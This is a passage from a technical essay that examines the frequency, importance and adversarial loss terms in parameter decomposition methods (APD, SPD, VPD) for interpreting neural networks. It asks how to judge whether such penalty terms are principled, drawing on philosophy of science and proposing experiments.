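The second step adds up the lengths of the descriptions of what the model does at each position. Each description lists the important subcomponents and their parameters. A subcomponent that matters on N positions appears in N descriptions, and each appearance takes about (1/n) log₂ N + K bits per parameter. The total therefore has one term proportional to N log₂ N, which is the form of the frequency loss, and one proportional to N, which is the form of the importance loss.

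The derivation does not fix n, but 2 seems the natural value. If the decomposition reproduces the model exactly before rounding, the KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero and, for small rounding errors, grows with the square of the error. Each parameter then needs ½ log₂ N bits plus a constant, as the coin's probability of heads does, except that N here counts only the positions where the subcomponent matters.

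### Which description gets shorter

Bushnaq and colleagues don't apply the argument to an actual split, so the following check is not from their paper. With n = 1 and K = 0, splitting a component that matters on 1,024 positions into two that matter on 512 each reduces the bits needed for each parameter from 10 to 9. With an optimal code, naming the active component takes ℓ bits before the split and ℓ + 1 bits afterwards, because halving a component's frequency adds one bit to its name.

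| What the message contains | One component | Two components | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters at every use (bits per parameter) | 10,240 | 9,216 | −1,024 |
| Parameters once, in a dictionary (bits per parameter) | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Names of the active components (bits in total) | 1,024ℓ | 1,024(ℓ + 1) | +1,024 |

A rank-one piece of one of the model's 768-by-768 matrices has 1,536 parameters. If the message repeats them at every use, splitting saves nearly 1.6 million bits, and the longer names make little difference. If the sender transmits the dictionary once, splitting makes the message about 13,300 bits longer, including the names. A positive K lengthens it further, because K is counted for two components instead of one. With n = 2, the saving at every use is half as large, but splitting still shortens the first message and lengthens the second. Description length is usually measured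 with the dictionary transmitted once, so minimising it favours leaving the component whole.

The saving in the first row also depends on allowing each half to cause as much total damage as the original component could, so the pair may cause twice as much. If the pair has to stay within the original limit, each half gets half the tolerance and needs 1/n more bits per parameter. With n = 1, each parameter is back to 10 bits and the saving disappears.

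This holds beyond the example. If the sender transmits a component's parameters every time it is used, the shortest message for a fixed total damage gives every component the same precision, regardless of N. An extra bit of precision for a frequently used component prevents more damage, but it also lengthens the message in the same proportion. The message length is then proportional to the number of uses, which justifies the importance loss but gives no reason to add the frequency loss. Precision should grow with log₂ N only when the sender transmits each component's parameters once. The argument sets precision as if the parameters were sent once, in a dictionary, but counts message length as if they were sent at every use.

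One could build the dictionary first, with sensible precision for each entry, and then count how much a reader has to look at on each input. This measure is consistent, but the precision was chosen for a different purpose, and a reader who needs fewer digits could leave some out. The precision argument adds little support for the logarithm, though the two-circuits problem remains a reason for some penalty of this general kind.

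### Two recipients in the clustering cost

Another part of VPD separates the two kinds of message. A mechanism may involve several weight matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also provide a way to group subcomponents into larger components after training. It starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges groups to reduce

$$\sum_i s_i\,\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\, r_i\big)$$

where k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of positions where group i matters and r_i is its total rank.

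They explain the two parts of the cost by imagining two kinds of recipient. The first receives descriptions for a whole dataset. It gets the dictionary first, whose length is negligible when spread over a large dataset, and then needs only log₂ k bits to identify each active group. The second receives the description of a single position in isolation, so it needs the parameters themselves, whose length is proportional to the rank. The coefficient α sets the weight of the second kind relative to the first.

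Like the precision argument, this cost counts parameters at every use, but it assigns the same number of bits per unit of rank to frequently and rarely used groups. Splitting the component with 1,024 uses into two rank-one halves leaves the parameter part of the cost at 1,024α. The part for naming groups rises because k grows by one, which makes every name in the dataset slightly longer. With about 10,000 groups and 205 active at each position, the increase is about 970 bits over a training batch. The split would therefore raise the clustering cost, although it lowers the frequency loss.

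The clustering cost and the frequency loss can still work together, because they act at different stages. If two subcomponents never matter at the same time, merging them into a group of rank 2 doubles the number of parameters used whenever either one is needed, so the clustering cost keeps them separate. The clustering cost can't detect two circuits that are already inside one rank-one matrix, and the frequency loss is meant for that case.

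The coefficient α is also a free parameter. With 10,000 groups and α = 1, the formula implies that two equally common rank-one groups should merge if more than about 13% of each group's uses coincide with the other's. With α = 10, the threshold is 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the clustering, since most subcomponents made sense without it.

They also say that both penalties are substitutes for the actual aim, a short description of the model's computation. The parameters involved are only a proxy for this. They write that they "lack a principled, general-purpose measure" of how simple a subcomponent is.

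### Tolerance and batch size

The precision argument doesn't determine how strong the frequency loss should be, even if one accepts it in full. Each use takes (1/n) log₂ N + K bits per parameter, so the frequency coefficient should be 1/(nK) times the importance coefficient. With n = 1, VPD's ratio of one half implies K = 2, so a parameter needs 2 bits if its subcomponent matters once in a batch and 12 if it matters 1,024 times. But K depends on the tolerance ε, which the argument doesn't specify. Making the tolerance 16 times stricter adds 4 bits to K and reduces the ratio to one sixth.

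Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with a ratio of one half, which they then adjust based on the results. If the frequency coefficient is too low, training tends to produce fewer subcomponents, many of which have several unrelated meanings. Raising it also makes the decomposition sparser overall, so the importance coefficient may need to be lowered.

Batch size also affects the balance, because the logarithm contains a sum over the batch rather than a frequency. Doubling the batch doubles s_c and adds about 1 to the logarithm for every subcomponent that matters more than a few times per batch. With VPD's settings, this has the same effect as raising the importance coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0003. Keeping the same objective would therefore require halving the importance coefficient after doubling the batch, or setting it to zero after quadrupling the batch.

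The precision argument requires the damage across a batch to stay below ε, so a larger batch with the same ε means a stricter tolerance per position. Nothing in the argument justifies a batch of 32,768 positions in particular. The full training run covered about 13 billion positions, and counting uses over all of them would add 18.6 to the logarithm, which is like raising the importance coefficient tenfold.

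*Weights Read and Write Features* also gives the frequency loss a coefficient, one of eight in its objective. It sets the coefficients to keep the losses in the same proportions across models. This is a practical way to carry settings over to a new model, but it bases the penalty's strength on the sizes of the other losses rather than on a number of bits.

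## Telling a principled term from an ad hoc one

VPD's frequency loss addresses a clear problem, which is that one rank-one matrix can hold two unrelated circuits, but the logarithm in the loss is hard to derive. Similarly, with many penalties, someone notices a fault in the results, adds a term that reduces it, and finds a derivation later. Philosophers of science have studied the same pattern in theories that were given a new assumption after failing a test.

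### Rescuing a theory

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was departing from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet must be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 general relativity explained the anomaly without it.

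Le Verrier proposed both Neptune and Vulcan to save Newton's theory, and that motive doesn't by itself make a repair bad. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper argued that an added assumption must not make a theory harder to test. Both proposals meet this rule, because astronomers could look for each planet where Le Verrier predicted it would be. Imre Lakatos later distinguished three ways a repair can be ad hoc: it may predict nothing new, its new predictions may all fail (as Vulcan's did), or it may have no connection with the ideas that guide the rest of the research.

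A hypothesis fits the data equally well whether it came before or after them, so it is less obvious why the order should matter. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) that the order is evidence about how someone built the hypothesis. A person who has all the data can keep adjusting a hypothesis until it fits the noise. They have probably avoided this if they built it from half the data and it then correctly predicted the other half. If we can inspect how the hypothesis was built and see that it had few adjustable parts for the amount of data, the order may add no further evidence.

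In *A Coherentist Conception of Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2018), Samuel Schindler argues that a hypothesis that rescues a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor background knowledge gives a reason to believe it instead of some alternative. This criterion does not depend on when the hypothesis was proposed.

These ideas apply fairly directly to training objectives. The theory corresponds to the description of what the method is meant to find, the failed test to a defect in the method's output, and the repair to a new term. Following Schindler, the term is ad hoc if neither the method's aim nor what we know about networks favours its form over others that would remove the same defect. There can therefore be a good reason to add a term even if its form or coefficient is ad hoc.

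A researcher who inspects a few dozen components, adjusts the objective and inspects them again risks overfitting the objective to those examples, the same risk Hitchcock and Sober describe. If the researcher tries 20 useless changes, each with an independent 5% chance of making the components look better, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work. Testing that change on three new networks would almost always reveal the mistake, because a useless change would pass all three tests only about once in 8,000 tries.

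### How the terms of parameter decomposition gathered

The first version of the method was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) derived three requirements from the minimum description length principle. The components should sum to the network's weights, the network should need few components on any input, and each component should be simple. APD had one loss for each requirement.

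To compute the minimality loss, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output, then ran the network with only the k most important components and penalised any difference from the original output. The simplicity loss summed the singular values of each active component's matrices, each raised to a power p below 1, as a trainable substitute for the matrices' ranks. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained hidden activations to match the original network's, because the components could otherwise produce the right outputs by a different computation.

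APD found the known mechanisms in small toy networks, but often only after extensive tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* lists four problems with it. The designer had to choose k in advance, although nobody knows the right value for a real network. APD relied on gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing a component. Each component took as much memory as the whole network. The simplicity loss also shrank the components, which worked against the requirement that they sum to the original weights. The paper's new method, SPD, replaced k with learned causal importances and built its components from rank-one matrices, so it no longer needed a penalty on rank.

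| Term | Methods | Reason for adding it | Coefficient in VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the original weights | APD, SPD, VPD (as Delta-L2) | Components should sum to the network | 10,000,000 |
| Top-k reconstruction | APD | A few components should be enough | Dropped |
| Simplicity | APD | Each component should have low rank | Dropped |
| Stochastic reconstruction | SPD, VPD | Top-k needed a guess at k and relied on gradients | 0.5 |
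| Layer-by-layer reconstruction | SPD | Random removals in all layers at once gave a noisy signal | Merged into the stochastic term |
| Importance minimality | SPD, VPD | Every importance could otherwise be 1 | 0.0002 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | VPD | Random removals missed the most damaging ones | 0.5 |
| Frequency minimality | VPD | One subcomponent could hold two circuits | 0.0001 |

The number of losses rose from three to four to five, but the revisions also removed three earlier terms, so they did more than add patches. Other parts of the method changed too, with the introduction of an exponent that falls during training and a new network for predicting importances. Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method changed "many times in response to experimental results".

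VPD's two main additions have different origins. One is a loss whose form comes from SPD's published definition of an unimportant subcomponent. That definition already required that the subcomponent be removable in any combination with others, but SPD approximated this with random removals, which check it only on average. Bushnaq and colleagues found that an optimiser could choose far more damaging removals, which showed that the approximation was too weak, and they added the loss to prevent them.

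That definition doesn't cover how often a subcomponent matters. In SPD, rank one counted as simple enough, and the frequency loss changed this standard after Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that performed two functions. The loss fits the research programme because the general aim of simplicity goes back to APD, but its specific form has no source in APD.

Even the adversarial term needed some judgement. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and each unused one adds a little noise. If 100 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.1. An adversary that removes only the negative ones raises it to about 0.5, even though the network uses none of these circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch when they evaluate a decomposition. The measured damage still depends on how long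 the adversary searches. The KL divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand.

VPD's coefficients span 11 orders of magnitude, so they are a poor guide to what each term contributes. At the end of training, the objective totaled 24.6. Delta-L2, an auxiliary term, contributed about 24 of this (97%), adversarial reconstruction 0.29, stochastic reconstruction 0.12, and the two minimality terms together about 0.2. However, a term's size doesn't determine how strongly it affects the weights, and the results aren't very sensitive to the Delta-L2 coefficient. The recommended way to set this coefficient is to raise it tenfold at a time until the subcomponents reproduce the network almost perfectly with nothing removed.

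### Losses for dead latents

Sparse autoencoders acquired extra loss terms because some latents stop activating on any input during training. An inactive latent usually receives no gradient, so it stays inactive and takes up an unused place in the dictionary.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in about 10 million tokens. They added a loss, with a coefficient of 1/32, that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With this loss and better encoder initialization, 7% of the latents in their largest autoencoder were dead, compared with up to 90% in autoencoders without such measures.

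The dead-latent loss is ad hoc, since no theory of features implies it and its weight of 1/32 was chosen from experience. That isn't much of a criticism, because the loss helps the optimiser without changing what the SAE is trained to find. A revived latent is useful only if it also improves the main objective. Other remedies work too, and Anthropic's interpretability team reported in 2024 that under 1% of its latents died without such a loss after changes to initialisation and the training schedule.

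### Two faults that a new term could have hidden

A defect in the output may come from a mistake in the existing objective or the code. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps*, a post on APD, found a mistake in the simplicity loss by decomposing the identity matrix. When reconstruction had too little weight in the objective, APD divided the matrix into many small copies of itself. Each copy had full rank, yet the simplicity loss was low.

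The loss depends on a component's size as well as its rank. Suppose p is ½, and 400 components each hold an equal share of a ten-dimensional identity matrix. Each component has ten singular values of 1/400, whose square roots add up to a loss of 0.5. A rank-one component with a singular value of 1 has a loss of 1, so by this measure it is less simple than each of the rank-ten components.

The post fixed this by comparing each component's singular values with its overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares. By this measure, a rank-one matrix scores 1 at any scale and the small identity matrix scores about 32. The components then became visibly low-rank, although they still reconstructed the output badly when few were active. The author didn't recommend the change, because its theoretical behaviour might differ in other ways. A designer who saw only the full-rank components might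 have added a fourth loss to discourage them, instead of correcting what the third loss measured.

The other fault appeared in SPD. In a toy network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, SPD normally represents the output matrix as a single mechanism of rank 50. When the importance coefficient was too high, SPD split that mechanism into about 100 pieces, roughly one per input. The obvious explanation was that a strong sparsity penalty rewards splitting, and a designer might have responded by adding a penalty on the number of pieces.

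Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of the splitting came from the function that produced the importances. SPD let this function fall slightly below zero to keep gradients flowing. A negative importance allows a negative mask, which subtracts a subcomponent from the network instead of removing it. The definition of importance doesn't allow this. When they kept the masks at or above zero and used a separate rule to let gradients through, the splitting largely disappeared. A new penalty could have hidden the splitting while leaving the negative masks in place.

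The defect that motivated the frequency loss is unlikely to be an error of this kind, because in the ping pong construction the importance loss does not favor separating the circuits even if the code works perfectly.

### Tests of the reason

A reason is more convincing if it determines the formula before anyone sees the results. Someone who already has a formula can choose assumptions until they can derive it, as happened with the prior for variational dropout. When the argument was written matters less than whether it could have produced a different formula. One way to check is to give the argument to someone who hasn't seen the formula and ask what penalty follows. For VPD's precision argument, the answer depends on which message one counts and how the tolerance is divided after a split, so different readers could reasonably derive different penalties.

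The reason for a penalty should also inform the choice of coefficient. A known noise level can fix the coefficient completely, and a rule for how it changes with the amount of data is still useful. A reason can also show that the exact value hardly matters. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out that any importance coefficient above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one if arithmetic were exact, batch sampling added no noise, and unused mechanisms had no effect on the output. The penalty would then only choose among decompositions that already reconstruct perfectly, as a tiny L2 penalty does for the two thermometers.

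Real networks don't meet these conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the importance coefficient as one of the most sensitive settings in VPD. Setting it too high makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct badly, while setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active at once. A designer needs a stronger reason for a coefficient's value the more the result depends on it.

If a penalty measures a property of the network, the preferred solution shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices in how we describe the network or the data. We can test this by changing the units, substituting an equivalent set of weights or increasing the batch size. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD fails one version of this test. Rank is defined for each layer's matrix, so a computation spread over two layers can have a higher penalty than the same computation in one. Adjusting the coefficient can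 sometimes fix a failure, for instance when the batch size changes, but the rule for adjusting it then has to follow from the reason for the penalty.

### Tests of the results

A term that removes the defect it was designed to remove has passed a weak test. It should also predict something its designers didn't already know. Parameter decomposition as a whole has one clear success of this kind. Braun and colleagues argued in 2025 that their approach would not split features as the number of available components grew. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* checked this by inserting identity matrices into toy networks, and found exactly two subcomponents for a two-dimensional one and ten for a ten-dimensional one. (APD itself failed on these networks.)

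Bushnaq and colleagues then tried it on a language model, varying the number of available subcomponents from half the usual number to four times as many. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time. In transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

However, the explanation changed. Braun and colleagues had said that splitting would stop the components from summing to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a useless decomposition whose components do sum to the original weights. It has a separate component for every training input, plus one that is never used and supplies whatever the others need to reach the correct sum. The requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination excludes this decomposition. The absence of splitting in VPD also isn't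 evidence for its adversarial or frequency loss, since Bushnaq and colleagues report the same result with SPD, which had neither.

Another test is to train without the term and see whether a measure outside the objective gets worse. A measure inside the objective would be much less informative, because a term nearly always improves the quantity it trains on. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a control decomposition without the adversarial loss but otherwise identically. When they almost completely removed the unimportant subcomponents, the control reproduced the language model's predictions much less well than the decomposition trained with the loss. This measure is close to what the other reconstruction term trains, but it isn't the adversarial loss, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that the adversarial loss helps.

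All of their listed comparison runs include the frequency loss. A run without it would need a retuned importance coefficient, because deleting the frequency loss alone would also make the decomposition less sparse. Removing the loss would also test only whether some term is needed. Testing the logarithmic form requires replacing the logarithm with another function that removes the same defect.

Toy networks allow the most direct test because their designer can know the right answer. In one that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD's subcomponents pointed in the correct directions and had 99% of the correct length, compared with about 90% for APD. The right answer isn't always clear, even in a toy network. For the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, Braun and colleagues reported that the output matrix contained about 100 mechanisms. SPD found a single mechanism of rank 50, and the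 SPD paper attributed the earlier result to a badly chosen k.

The later paper also acknowledges that it was unclear before the experiment which answer was right. It supports the new answer with other evidence, including a closer match to how the network's neurons contribute to each output. Still, the method was judged against an answer chosen partly because of the method's own result. Circuits built into the weights by hand make a better test.

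### Four penalties compared

The table applies these tests to four penalties. "Open" marks a test without a clear result.

| Test | Weight decay | L1 in SAEs | JumpReLU frequency penalty | VPD frequency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason fixes the form in advance | Only for linear models with a Gaussian prior | No, L1 replaces the intended L0 | No, the square was the simplest choice | No, it supports only faster-than-linear growth |
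| Reason constrains the coefficient | Partly, through the amount of data | No | Partly, through the 10% cut-off | No |
| Result survives a change of units, weights or batch size | No, it depends on units and on how weights describe the function | Only if each direction has a fixed length | Yes for scale and batch size | Yes for scale, no for batch size |
| Makes a successful further prediction | Partly, the best λ falls with more data, but a rival account predicts this too | Yes for sparsity in vision, where entries resembled cells' responses | Doubtful, since busy latents seem to span real subspaces | Open |
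| Removal harms an independent measure | Yes, error on new data rises | No, if another sparsity term replaces it | Mixed | Open |
| Recovers known answers in toy models | Mixed | Yes for independent features, no for nested ones | Open | Open |

Counting the tests a term passes would be misleading, because how much each test matters depends on what the term is for. Weight decay does poorly on the first three rows, but few practitioners should worry, because they use it to improve predictions and can measure the improvement. L1 was always a substitute for L0. Its weaknesses, such as shrinkage, are reasons to use a better substitute, but they don't weaken the case for sparsity.

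The quadratic frequency penalty on JumpReLU latents does not depend on batch size, but later work cast doubt on the assumption that frequently active latents are a defect. VPD's frequency loss addresses a defect that clearly can occur, but its form and strength are largely conventions. The open cells matter most for VPD, because the frequency loss helps define what a subcomponent is and there is little else to judge it by.

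### The case for judging by results

A pragmatist would say that these tests give too much weight to reasons, because a term's derivation is a poor guide to whether to keep it. APD's simplicity loss came almost directly from the minimum description length principle, but it shrank the components, depended on their scale and conflicted with another loss. SPD got better results by dropping it. The dead-latent loss worked even though it came from no principle.

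Penalty terms are easy to derive from some principle, because almost any penalty corresponds to some prior and any network has a short description in some code. Asking researchers for a principled reason may therefore mostly lead them to write better rationalizations for terms they had already chosen.

Many choices in an objective that look unprincipled are made for practical reasons. VPD starts training with a higher exponent in its minimality losses, which is easier to optimise, and then lowers it. Bushnaq and colleagues also reuse the same adversary across batches, which they call "more computationally efficient, but not principled". They check the result with a new adversary that searches for longer. A surrogate or schedule needs no further justification if it improves the intended quantity.

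On this view, the proper test of a decomposition is whether it helps people do something, such as predict a model's behaviour or change it without side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt at such a test. They found a subcomponent that mattered on the opening characters of emoticons and edited it by hand so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. They compared the edit with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small low-rank addition to the weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They call the result preliminary and the task cherry-picked. Because the experiment compares editing with fine-tuning, it also can't show whether any one of VPD's five terms is useful.

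I would accept most of this for terms that help the optimiser.

On both views, an outside measurement settles those cases, and a derivation written afterwards proves little. The two views differ on terms that define the target. People want to use interpretability to find mechanisms that nobody has thought to look for, and success at this can't be scored with any existing task. A decomposition that does well on ten known tasks may still divide the rest of the network in the wrong places. Most of the evidence that it divides the rest correctly then comes from the reasons behind its objective.

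Tasks and scores also have adjustable parts. To measure how coherent VPD's subcomponents are, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several inputs on which a subcomponent matters and one on which it doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The scores improved drastically when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. They defend this threshold by pointing out that rounding the masks at 0.1 hardly changes the model's loss (2.95 compared with 2.94), which is a fair reason independent of the scores. Without such a reason, choosing a threshold by its scores would carry the same risk of overfitting as choosing a penalty by its results.

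The disagreement also depends on whether a network has one correct decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds, the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. They suspect that many different decompositions may be equally faithful. If so, the pragmatist is right that researchers can choose between them based on usefulness, but researchers should be more cautious about calling the chosen one the network's mechanisms.

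### Experiments that could decide a case

The most useful experiment for the frequency loss would compare several objectives on networks not used to develop VPD: one with no frequency term, one with the logarithm, and others with a square or a power slightly above 1. Researchers would tune each objective separately so that all reach the same number of active subcomponents and similar reconstruction quality. They would choose the measures in advance, such as whether editing one subcomponent changes one behaviour and leaves others alone.

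If the logarithm did best on several such networks, that would support its form even without a good derivation. If all the faster-than-linear penalties did equally well, the two-circuits argument would explain the benefit, and the logarithm would be only a convenient choice. If the version without a frequency term did just as well, there would be little reason to keep that term. Bushnaq and colleagues have already trained VPD with five seeds and at four sizes on their 67-million-parameter model, so a comparison at that scale looks feasible.

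The ping pong construction allows an easier test because its 64 circuits are known exactly. A frequency loss that works as intended should recover all 64 over a reasonable range of coefficients and batch sizes. Researchers could then make some circuits active together more often, to see how much overlap the method can handle before it stops separating them and whether the formula predicts that point.

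The precision argument implies that if errors in different subcomponents do similar damage each time they matter, a subcomponent that matters 1,024 times as often as another should need 5 more bits per parameter if the damage grows with the square of the error, or 10 more if it grows in proportion to the error. Rounding the subcomponents one at a time would test this. If the prediction failed, the argument would lose its main assumption. If it held, the argument would still need to explain why the description should count a subcomponent's parameters every time it is used.

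Bushnaq and colleagues consider parameter decomposition more or less ready to apply at scale to models that people care about. These experiments will be harder to run on those models, because larger models take more compute to decompose repeatedly and nobody knows their circuits in advance.
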